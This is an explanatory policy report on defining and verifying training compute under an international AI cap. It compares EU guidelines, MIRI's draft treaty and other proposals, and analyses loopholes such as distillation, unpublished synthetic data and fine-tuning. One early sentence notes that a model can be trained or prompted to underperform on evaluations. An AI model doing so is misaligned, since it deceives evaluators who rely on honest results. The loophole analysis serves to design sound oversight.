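# Broad and verifiable definitions of training compute under an international cap

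## What a training-compute cap counts and how a count is checked

A training-compute cap limits the number of operations that a developer may use to train an AI model. Most of these are floating-point additions and multiplications, so the unit is FLOP, short for floating-point operations. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or group of chips can perform them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second and so completes about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a developer roughly 53,000 chip-weeks.

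An international cap would require states to keep every developer on their territory below the limit and to let other states check that they do. States would first have to agree on which compute counts. A broad definition includes all compute that helped make the model more capable. A narrow definition includes only compute that an outside inspector could confirm. This is usually the compute used in runs that change the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour).

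### Why compute stands in for capability

The proposals seek to limit capability by capping compute, because capability is hard to limit directly. Evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and a developer can train or prompt it to underperform. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, rejects evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. The paper calls compute a pragmatic, if indirect, proxy.

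The empirical support comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as developers use more compute to train it. Lower error tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, and that an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. They also consider compute hard to circumvent, since a developer who trains with less of it will generally get a weaker model. This argument holds only if the count includes the compute that produced the capability, because a developer who can move work into an uncounted activity will lose much less capability.

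Training compute also becomes a weaker proxy for capability over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold admits stronger models each year. Partly for this reason, Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds should serve as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination, and that compute alone should not determine what restrictions a model ultimately faces. If a filter catches a harmless model, a later evaluation can clear it. A cap relies on the count itself to decide what is banned, so errors in the count carry over into the ban.

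Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that heavier use. They argue that the limit should be low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and they also propose restricting research into better algorithms.

### The thresholds in existing proposals

No international cap is in force. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the former US Executive Order 14110 set one of 10²⁶. A developer who crossed either threshold took on duties such as notification and safety testing but could still train the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which surveys jurisdictions including the EU, the US and the UK, none has an independent technical means of checking the training compute that developers report. Nor can any rule out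 that a developer avoided a threshold through fine-tuning, distillation or splitting a run across reporting boundaries.

The politics are no further along. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about slowing automated AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*), which implies that the tools do not yet exist. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable US–China limit may not be achievable. Technical work continues, and a working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposes a system that rival states could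 fit quickly to existing data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four specify thresholds: the two already mentioned, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification and don't specify a threshold.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above |
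|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest ban threshold is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. It would exceed the lowest threshold but use 0.4 per cent of the highest. Only Scher and colleagues set a separate ban threshold for post-training, the work that follows the main training run, at 10²³ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, whatever its size. Enforcing either provision requires inspectors who can tell one stage of development from another.

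### Where the compute goes

An entry is any kind of computation that a counting rule may include or exclude. The entries follow from how developers make a model.

Before the main run, a developer carries out *experiments*, training smaller models to choose the design and settings. Then, in *pre-training*, the model processes a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and a training algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each adjustment is called a parameter update. Pre-training at the frontier has typically occupied thousands of chips for two to four months; Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Some runs fail or give poor results, and these *abandoned runs* use compute but contribute no parameters to the released model.

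*Fine-tuning* continues updating the parameters on a smaller, selected set of material, such as model answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scorer marks the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning yields two entries: the *rollouts*, which are the attempts and change no parameters, and the *reinforcement-learning updates* that follow from them.

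A developer may also have a model write training material, and the compute used to generate this *synthetic data* is another entry in the count. In distillation, the developer trains one model on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. A *reward model* scores rollouts or answers. Teachers and reward models both take compute to train and more compute to run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, traces how this compute adds up in Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI. For a single stage of post-training, AllenAI collected answers from its own model and a pool of external ones, had another capable model grade them, and trained on pairs of better and worse answers. A developer who follows this method may well rent some of those models from other companies.

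The last entry is *use after release*, when customers run the finished model. They can often get better answers by letting it reason for longer, with no change to its parameters. Developers also train on some of the results. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical company that spends 19 per cent of its compute on serving customers and later trains on 2 per cent of that portion. The figures are illustrative, but the case is awkward for any counting rule, because a computation that served a customer can become data generation if the developer later decides to train on the result.

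### Two formulas for estimating compute

The hardware-based estimate starts from the machines:

C = N · L · H · U

Training compute can be estimated from hardware use as C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed the chips reached. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, the result is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

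Utilisation is the least certain term. Erben and colleagues note that it usually falls between 20 and 60 per cent for language models, so an inspector who knew the other three terms exactly could still be left with a threefold range for total compute. Peak speed also depends on numerical precision, because chips work roughly twice as fast when they store numbers at half the precision. The Commission counts every operation the same at any precision.

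The same formula gives the maximum compute a group of chips can perform in a given time. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent utilisation and the peak speed above, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the proposal's monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans training.

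The architecture-based estimate starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, with a token counted again each time the developer reuses it. The factor of 6 is the sum of the operations per parameter, per token, in the two passes of a training step. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 · P operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4 · P. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the Commission's guidelines give a total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

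For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, P counts only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is usually small. Erben and colleagues put the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ by a detailed calculation. Training mainly on texts longer than about 100,000 tokens would require the detailed calculation.

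Generating a token takes about 2 · P operations. To produce text, a model runs a forward pass, outputs one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Generation needs no backward pass, which takes another 4 · P in training, because there is no error to trace back and no parameter to change. Training on a token therefore takes about as much compute as generating three. Generating samples that are later discarded can still use a lot of compute. The Commission's guidelines describe a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. If the samples are equally long and the generating model is the same size as the one in training, generation takes 200 · P operations for each token of sample length and one round of training takes 60 · P.

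The rule gives every entry an approximate price:

| Entry | Cost per token | Changes the released model's parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 · P | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 6 · P | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 6 · P | Yes |
| Rollouts | 2 · P | No |
| Synthetic data | 2 · P of the generating model | No |
| Running a teacher or reward model | 2 · P of that model | No |
| Training a teacher or reward model | 6 · P of that model | No |
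| Experiments and abandoned runs | 6 · P of the model on trial | No |
| Use after release | 2 · P | No |

Where developers have published enough to apply both formulas, the results are close, with Erben and colleagues finding an average difference of about 1.4 times across 23 models. A hardware-based formula counts everything that ran on the chips, including techniques nobody had thought to list, but it cannot divide the total among entries, and it misses work done on another company's chips. An architecture-based formula can estimate each entry separately, but it needs parameter and token counts, which developers tend to guard more closely than their chip numbers.

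### What an inspector might have to go on

Inspectors can apply a counting rule only to chips they know about; finding hidden data centres is a separate problem. For known chips, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe a large number of possible checks. The evidence, whose reliability varies a good deal, is of these kinds:

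- **Chip inventories:** registries, site visits and cameras show how many chips of which type a facility holds.
- **Power:** electricity records show when the chips were working and roughly how hard.
- **Network traffic:** the data passing between chips helps to separate training, which needs constant exchange, from generating text, which needs little.
- **Usage logs:** on the website of their proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) show a log with the type of workload, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data for each job.
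- **Code and data:** training programs and datasets reveal P and D, and let inspectors rerun part of a declared job.
- **Interviews:** staff and whistleblowers can describe what a run was for and whether the records omit anything.

Pre-training shows up in nearly all of these. It keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for months, and it leaves behind a dataset and a program that someone could rerun. Rollouts and synthetic data are harder to identify, because the chips perform the same forward passes as they do for a paying customer. Workload classification means judging from observable signs whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. It may establish that a model was running, but the purpose depends on where the text went afterwards, and the developer's own log may be the only record of that. Experiments can be small and scattered, and another company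 may have trained the teacher model years earlier.

The entries that make a count complete often leave the least distinctive evidence, but there are exceptions. An abandoned full-scale run is as conspicuous as a successful one, and a short fine-tuning run changes the parameters while leaving few traces. A cap can treat an entry that inspectors cannot confirm in three ways. It can accept the figure that the developer or state reports (declaration), use an agreed rule to derive a figure from something inspectors can observe, such as the number of chips or the size of the final run (formula), or leave the entry out of the count (omission).

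## The case for counting all compute that improves a model

The argument for a broad definition is that a cap meant to limit capability fails to the extent that developers can gain capability from uncounted compute. Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP covers only the runs that update a model's parameters. Before such a run, a developer could use another 10²⁵ FLOP to generate and sort better training data, and none of it would count toward the cap. After reaching the cap, the developer could no longer legally do counted work but could still do as much uncounted work as it could pay for.

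Developers already count selectively, even without a cap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer put its direct development costs at under $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more capable model whose outputs had helped to train V3. Casper and colleagues expect that loose standards would give developers more reason to shift work into exempt activities. Their first principle is therefore to count everything a developer spends on a project, including work the final model did not strictly need and versions the developer tried and dropped.

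### The Commission's general rule

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines define training compute broadly and in enough detail to apply. It wrote them for the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, but a cap could use the same definition. The Act's preamble counts compute used across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission thought a complete list of such activities unworkable because they vary widely and change quickly, so it set a general rule that a developer should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

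The same guidelines use a narrow definition for the 10²³ FLOP threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, developers count only the compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Only developers who might be near 10²⁵ FLOP have to attempt the fuller count.

The European Commission's first version was less inclusive. Its April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, would have had developers count only work that formed part of training or fed directly into it. It excluded research, smaller test runs and the search for good settings before the main pre-training run. The July text dropped this time cut-off, and the test is now whether the compute contributed to capability, so an automated search for good settings may count. The Commission does not appear to have changed the rule since,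 as its publication page lists only the text of 18 July 2025.

The general rule extends to synthetic data that is not publicly available. A developer must count the forward passes that produced the data, including those for samples it discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer keeps ten samples out of 100, and all 100 count because the developer needed them all to find the ten. Counting only the ten would understate the compute used to generate the data tenfold, and the error would grow if the developer kept a smaller share.

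The second concerns models built from the parameters of other models. A developer can average the parameters of two trained models, or use one model's parameters as the starting point for another. The compute used to train every contributing model then counts toward the new model's total. Averaging two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train needs almost no compute, but the merged model's count would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the EU threshold.

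### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines also list compute that developers need not count, for various reasons. Only the exclusion for publicly available synthetic data is based on what can be checked. Developers need not count the compute used to generate this data, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data. A developer who collects text from the web can't tell which pages a model generated, let alone how much compute that took.

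A developer could exploit this exclusion by generating a dataset, publishing it, and then training on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Publishing would give the data to competitors, which limits the appeal, but a group of companies in one country might accept that. Casper and colleagues have a similar exemption for open models and datasets that a developer obtains free from others, but they suggest that a resource should still count if the same developer released it recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Their definition of a developer includes companies in formal partnership, so two partners could not use the exemption by passing a half-finished model between them as an open release.

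A second group of exclusions covers work that adds nothing to capability. It includes evaluations, red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed. Casper and colleagues would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because counting it toward the cap would discourage it. They say developers should have to justify each such exemption in a form that auditors can check, since it is easy to present ordinary improvements as safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended excluding recomputation and discarded branches of development, but Casper and colleagues argue that these exemptions would create loopholes.

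The Commission also excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". Its examples are exploratory research that leads to a more efficient training method, and failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. This is a much larger concession, because such research can improve a model considerably. A developer who runs hundreds of small trials before choosing a design has used the compute for those trials to get a better model. The exclusion also depends on a human doing the learning. As worded, it no longer applies if an AI system designs the trials, reads the results and adjusts the next run, so an inspector would have to find out whether a human or an AI system drew the lesson.

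The last exclusions are the hardest to reconcile with the general rule. Developers need not count the compute used to train a teacher for distillation, or to train auxiliary models such as reward models. The guidelines give no reason for either exclusion. Under the rule on synthetic data, developers must still count the compute used to run a teacher to produce private training data. The count therefore depends on how capability passes from one model to another. Suppose a teacher is trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a new model with 5 × 10²⁴. If the new model starts from the teacher's parameters, its count is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it starts from random parameters and learns from the teacher's outputs, its count is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP plus the compute used to generate those outputs.

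This matters less under a notification rule, since the teacher may itself trigger the duties. Under a cap of 10²⁵, both models in the example would be legal, and the developer could use the second as the teacher of a third, with each generation starting from a fresh allowance. Models trained before the cap took effect could also go on serving as teachers, even though they may exceed the cap many times over.

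### Counting back through earlier models

A 2023 proposal for rules on large training runs closes these gaps by counting a run's whole *compute graph*, meaning all the computations in its causal history. The count includes the run itself, any base model that the developer is fine-tuning, and any model that may have generated some of the training data. The same rule applies to each of those models in turn, back to September 2021. Inspectors would supervise runs above one threshold and could pause them, while runs above a higher threshold would be illegal by default. A developer who starts from random numbers and uses only data that provably existed before September 2021 would not have to account for any earlier compute.

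Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a similar measure for the 10²⁷ FLOP cap. The essay's *Appendixes* define the *compute causal graph* of a model's output as every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. A computation counts if the link is in doubt. The count extends back through earlier models but stops wherever a human has significantly changed the material. It includes the base model, fine-tuning and data preparation for a fine-tuned model, and the teacher's training for a distilled model. If a developer trains several models and a person discards all but one, the discarded models do not count.

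These rules come closest to the stated aim of a broad definition, but they become impractical in several places, most seriously on the open web. Almost any large collection of web text written since chatbots came into wide use includes some model-written text, usually unlabelled. Suppose a university trains a small model with 10²² FLOP on such a collection, and a few pages in it came from Llama 3.1 405B. A rule that includes every model that may have generated some of the data would add Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, raising the university's count almost four-thousandfold because of a few pages that contributed next to nothing. The safe harbour helps little, because a model trained only on data from before September 2021 would know nothing of later events. Aguirre's stopping point helps where a person has rewritten the text, but someone would have to check each document for rewriting and decide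 how much is significant.

When models share an ancestor, its compute can be counted more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 10²⁴ FLOP and makes two fine-tuned versions of it with 10²³ FLOP each. Both versions then generate data for a new model, which takes another 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Leaving aside the compute used for generation, the separate computations total 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the declared totals of the two versions to the new model's own training compute would give 3.2 × 10²⁴, because both versions' totals include the base model. To avoid this, inspectors would need each model's full ancestry as well as its total. Much of that ancestry may belong to other companies, some of them in countries outside the agreement, that had no obligation to keep records at the time.

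The causal test also has no natural limit. If a developer's engineers use an AI assistant to write the training program, a different answer from the assistant could have changed the model. Read literally, Aguirre's definition would then include the compute used to train the assistant, unless an engineer had changed the code enough to break the causal chain. Such breaks will become rarer as developers hand more of the work to AI systems.

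Casper and colleagues avoid most of the tracing by counting what the developer does, buys or obtains through a partnership, and excluding open resources from others. They exclude these resources because the compute behind open models and data is often impossible to establish, and because everyone can already use them, which sets a common baseline. The broad definitions therefore share a principle but differ in how they treat several of the largest entries.

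| Entry | European Commission | 2023 compute graph | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless open and from others |
| Training a teacher | Does not count | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless open and from others |
| Public synthetic data made by others | Does not count | Counts | Counts, up to a significant human change | Does not count if free |
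| Discarded trial models | Do not count if only humans learnt from them | No specific rule | Do not count if a human discarded them | Count |

### Four ways around a training threshold

Even a broad definition of training compute does not capture every way to gain capability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), written before the Commission's guidelines appeared, examines four techniques that could let a developer stay below the EU and former US reporting thresholds, and proposes a remedy for each. In some cases, the developer uses the compute but a narrow rule does not count it. In others, the developer uses less compute, so there is nothing more for a broader rule to count.

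Fine-tuning matters mainly because its compute can go uncounted. The former US order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could have trained a model to just below the threshold and called the rest of the training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would add fine-tuning to the count once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. They derive this figure from a scaling law in which a model's error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15. Since measured error varies by about 1 per cent, they look for a 2 per cent fall before concluding that the model has improved. That fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute, and they round the 14.4 per cent increase up to 15.

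The exemption below that level would spare regulators from tracking the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models that the sharing site Hugging Face listed at the end of 2024. But it has two weaknesses as part of a cap. First, for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, 15 per cent is 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the entire training allowance that Scher and colleagues propose. Second, the calculation depends on fine-tuning being worth no more per operation than pre-training, yet Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a technique that greatly improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

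*Model reuse* covers distillation and two related methods in which trained reinforcement-learning agents help to train new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten, but the evidence for that figure is mixed. In one reinforcement-learning study, an agent with expert teachers matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. For language models, much of the support comes from comparisons of size, such as a student with a tenth of its teacher's compute, and a smaller student may not perform as well as its teacher. In the direct comparison of performance that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the best distilled models used 60 per cent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

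They offer two remedies. One is to regulate any student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. A cap would already forbid such a teacher, so this remedy would mainly catch students of models trained before the agreement or in secret. The other is to divide the threshold by ten for any model that a developer makes by reuse. This would also apply when the teacher was below the threshold, but it would treat a student that learnt a great deal from its teacher the same as one that learnt a little.

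*Model expansion* means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger one. In published experiments, this took between 20 and 76 per cent less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch. If the original training and the expansion are each below the cap but together exceed it, the model is over the cap under the Commission's rule on reused parameters. If the total is still below the cap, the developer has found a more efficient method, and a complete count will correctly show less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for expanded models, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to allow for the largest reductions. This adjusts the limit itself, as states would have to do for any other improvement in algorithms.

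Extra *inference* (running a trained model) raises a different difficulty, because a developer can train a weaker model and let it use more compute on each request, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, where gains continue for longer, using 100,000 to a million times the usual amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. They would convert the extra inference into equivalent training compute and add it to the count. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run at a thousand times the usual level would then count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

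The conversion rates come from a few benchmarks and vary with the task, and Pistillo and Villalobos call their example illustrative. If a cap relied on these rates, a model's count would also change each time a customer changed a setting. Aguirre instead pairs the training cap with a separate limit on inference of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about what 100,000 H100 chips deliver at full speed. A separate limit keeps the training count fixed once training ends and avoids the need to convert inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. Inference that produces training data would still belong in the training count.

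### The reply to the charge that nobody could enforce it

The main objection to all these rules is that inspectors cannot confirm many of the entries. Defenders of a broad definition partly accept this. The Commission acknowledged in its April draft that a developer who buys synthetic data may know neither the compute behind it nor the share of samples the seller rejected. A seller who kept one sample in a hundred used ten times as much compute per kept sample as one who kept one in ten, and the finished datasets might look alike.

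Casper and colleagues reply that accountants manage the same difficulty. Companies estimate the fair value of assets that have no market price, and they must show how they did it. Developers could do the same for compute by submitting an itemised report that justifies each estimate and exemption, which auditors could check. Regulators would publish approved methods and tolerable margins of error. Casper and colleagues would also set a separate threshold for money spent. A developer who rents another company's model may not learn how many operations it performed, but there is a record of the payment. The spending threshold would also make it harder to hide work by switching from machine-made data, which uses a lot of compute, to data written by people, which uses none but costs more.

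The Commission lets developers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report, but they must document their assumptions. The April draft had accepted approximations only where they changed the result by less than 5 per cent. The Commission says it widened the margin because cumulative compute is difficult to estimate precisely, especially before training is complete.

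An error of that size does little harm under a notification duty, but a cap would have to allow for it. A developer who reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. To be sure that nobody exceeded 10²⁵, states would have to reject any declared count above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer with precise records would then lose nearly a quarter of its allowance to cover other developers' errors.

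The EU can at least put pressure on a developer whose figures look wrong. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers where those discussions fall short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

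This reply is convincing when a regulator has authority over the company that files the report, but it is weaker between rival states. An auditor can check a payment against the seller's records. When a developer generates data on its own chips, no other party has records to check, and the developer's government may also prefer the lower figure. Casper and colleagues assume a regulator who wants the true figure, and they did not write their proposal for an international agreement.

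A broad definition of training compute can deter some evasion that inspectors could not detect by themselves. If a cap omits data generation, a developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP for it has broken no rule, and an employee who knows about it has no violation to report. Once the cap includes data generation, the developer has to file a false declaration to hide it, and a leaked log or a single witness could expose the breach. This deterrent depends on employees being able to report safely and on other states acting on what they learn.

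## The case for counting only what inspectors can confirm

The argument for a narrow definition begins with the fact that employees can report a false declaration more safely in some countries than in others. A clause that depends on such reports will therefore bind some states more tightly than others. Rival states will not rely on a limit they cannot check, and a clause that nobody can check favours states that are willing to cheat.

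Suppose two rivals agree to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP that includes data generation. A developer in the first state uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate training data, declares it, and has 6 × 10²⁴ left for training. A developer in the second state generates the same data, declares none of it, and uses the full 10²⁵ for training. Inspectors who can confirm only the training runs will find nothing wrong in either country, yet the second developer has trained with two-thirds more compute. If the first state suspects this, it has a reason to cheat as well. Under a narrow cap, both developers could train with 10²⁵ FLOP, and neither would gain anything by lying about the data.

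Scher and Thiergart expect some governments to see an advantage in violating an agreement, and conclude that each side needs evidence of the other's compliance. Their report concentrates on limits to pre-training, partly because the possible checks on such limits can be broken down clearly, but they accept that states may later have to limit post-training or inference. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the former US order showed that a government can require compute reports, but nobody has tested the accuracy of those reports under adversarial conditions.

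Checking more entries also reveals more secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a US–China agreement to declare large training runs and argues that every added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Confirming a count of data generation would be especially revealing, because inspectors would have to track what a developer's models generated and which parts were used in training. If inspectors get less access, doubts remain, and Daley expects domestic opponents to use those doubts to demand still more assurance.

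### How the MIRI draft defines a training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, has drafted an international agreement that contains something close to a narrow rule. The 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presented it again in May as an example of what states could agree to.

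The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". It lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by playing games or doing tasks against itself. It also covers large searches for good settings if they update parameters. Including fine-tuning closes the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos found in the former US order.

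This definition does not include data generation as a separate activity. The draft mentions it only in its definition of the methods used to create frontier models, alongside data curation and training algorithms. If a developer runs a finished model for a month to write training text, no parameters change, so on the plain wording none of that compute counts toward the later run that learns from the text. The notes on the definitions do not discuss the omission, so it may be an oversight rather than a judgement about what inspectors could confirm.

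It is less clear whether rollouts count. The definition includes reinforcement learning, which cannot work without rollouts, so one could count all the compute it uses, but one could also count only the steps that optimise parameters. The choice could decide whether a run is legal. If a developer post-trains an existing model with 4 × 10²² FLOP of updates and 8 × 10²² of rollouts, the total of 1.2 × 10²³ exceeds the draft's post-training limit of 10²³, but the updates alone are less than half the limit.

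The inclusive reading seems better, because the draft also names self-play, which is largely generated play. But a developer could get around that reading by generating and scoring the attempts in one month, saving the best, and fine-tuning on them in the next. The first month's work would then count as data generation, which the definition leaves out.

The draft also sets limits for each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Read literally, it would allow a developer to post-train a model three times with 9 × 10²² FLOP each. Elsewhere Scher and colleagues describe the limit as applying to total training FLOP, so they presumably want the runs added together. A final treaty would have to include that rule. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, FLOP accounting still has ambiguities that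 need more work.

### Tying the count to the number of chips

The wording of the definition matters less if nobody has enough unmonitored chips to train much. The draft limits each cluster outside monitored sites to 16 H100s. Chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if fast links connect them, or if they work on a job together. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must bring its larger clusters into declared sites and submit a register of them. It must then update the register at least every 90 days.

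Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to fit the training thresholds. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's peak speed to about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

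These times are shorter than the 18 days and five years that follow from assuming 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, which is sensible for estimating how fast a violator could move.

A limit on capacity applies whatever the chips are doing. At the speed above, 16 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, whether their owner used them to train a model or to generate data. For undeclared chips, the draft therefore limits every entry without having to define any. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also regulate capacity but start at much higher thresholds. Miotti and colleagues' proposal starts at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and Aguirre's at 10¹⁸, roughly 6 and 60 times the 16-bit peak speed of 16 H100s.

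Clusters this small are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think states could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. A state that hid ten such clusters and made them work together could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days, ignoring the time lost to slow links between sites. The draft forbids this and restricts research into training across scattered sites, but inspectors would still have to find the clusters to enforce the ban.

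At declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and check what they are doing. The draft lets them use methods such as cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. The body that runs the inspections could also require slower links between chips, so that the chips can run models but not train them efficiently. This suits a narrow definition, though it would not stop anyone from generating training data.

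### What the draft relies on besides the count

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. They therefore combine the compute count with other controls, which also have to make up for whatever the count misses.

The low limit provides some margin. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars, which is tiny for a frontier developer. MIRI describes the choice as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality that exist before the agreement. Leaving data generation uncounted makes that gamble riskier, because the purpose of generating data is to improve the quality of training data.

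The draft also restricts runs above 10²² FLOP to techniques on an approved list, which MIRI expects to include algorithms that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. The list could presumably cover ways of generating data, so that inspectors could refuse a run that relied on an unapproved one. But it would not limit how much developers used an approved method. They already train on model-written text and could generate a hundred times as much without any new technique.

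Before a run above 10²² FLOP starts, the state would have to give inspectors all the training code, supervised access to all the training data, and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The inspecting body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it saw worrying capabilities. Inspectors could tell from the code whether the run generates rollouts during training. They could see from the data what the model is learning from, but not how much compute was used to produce that data.

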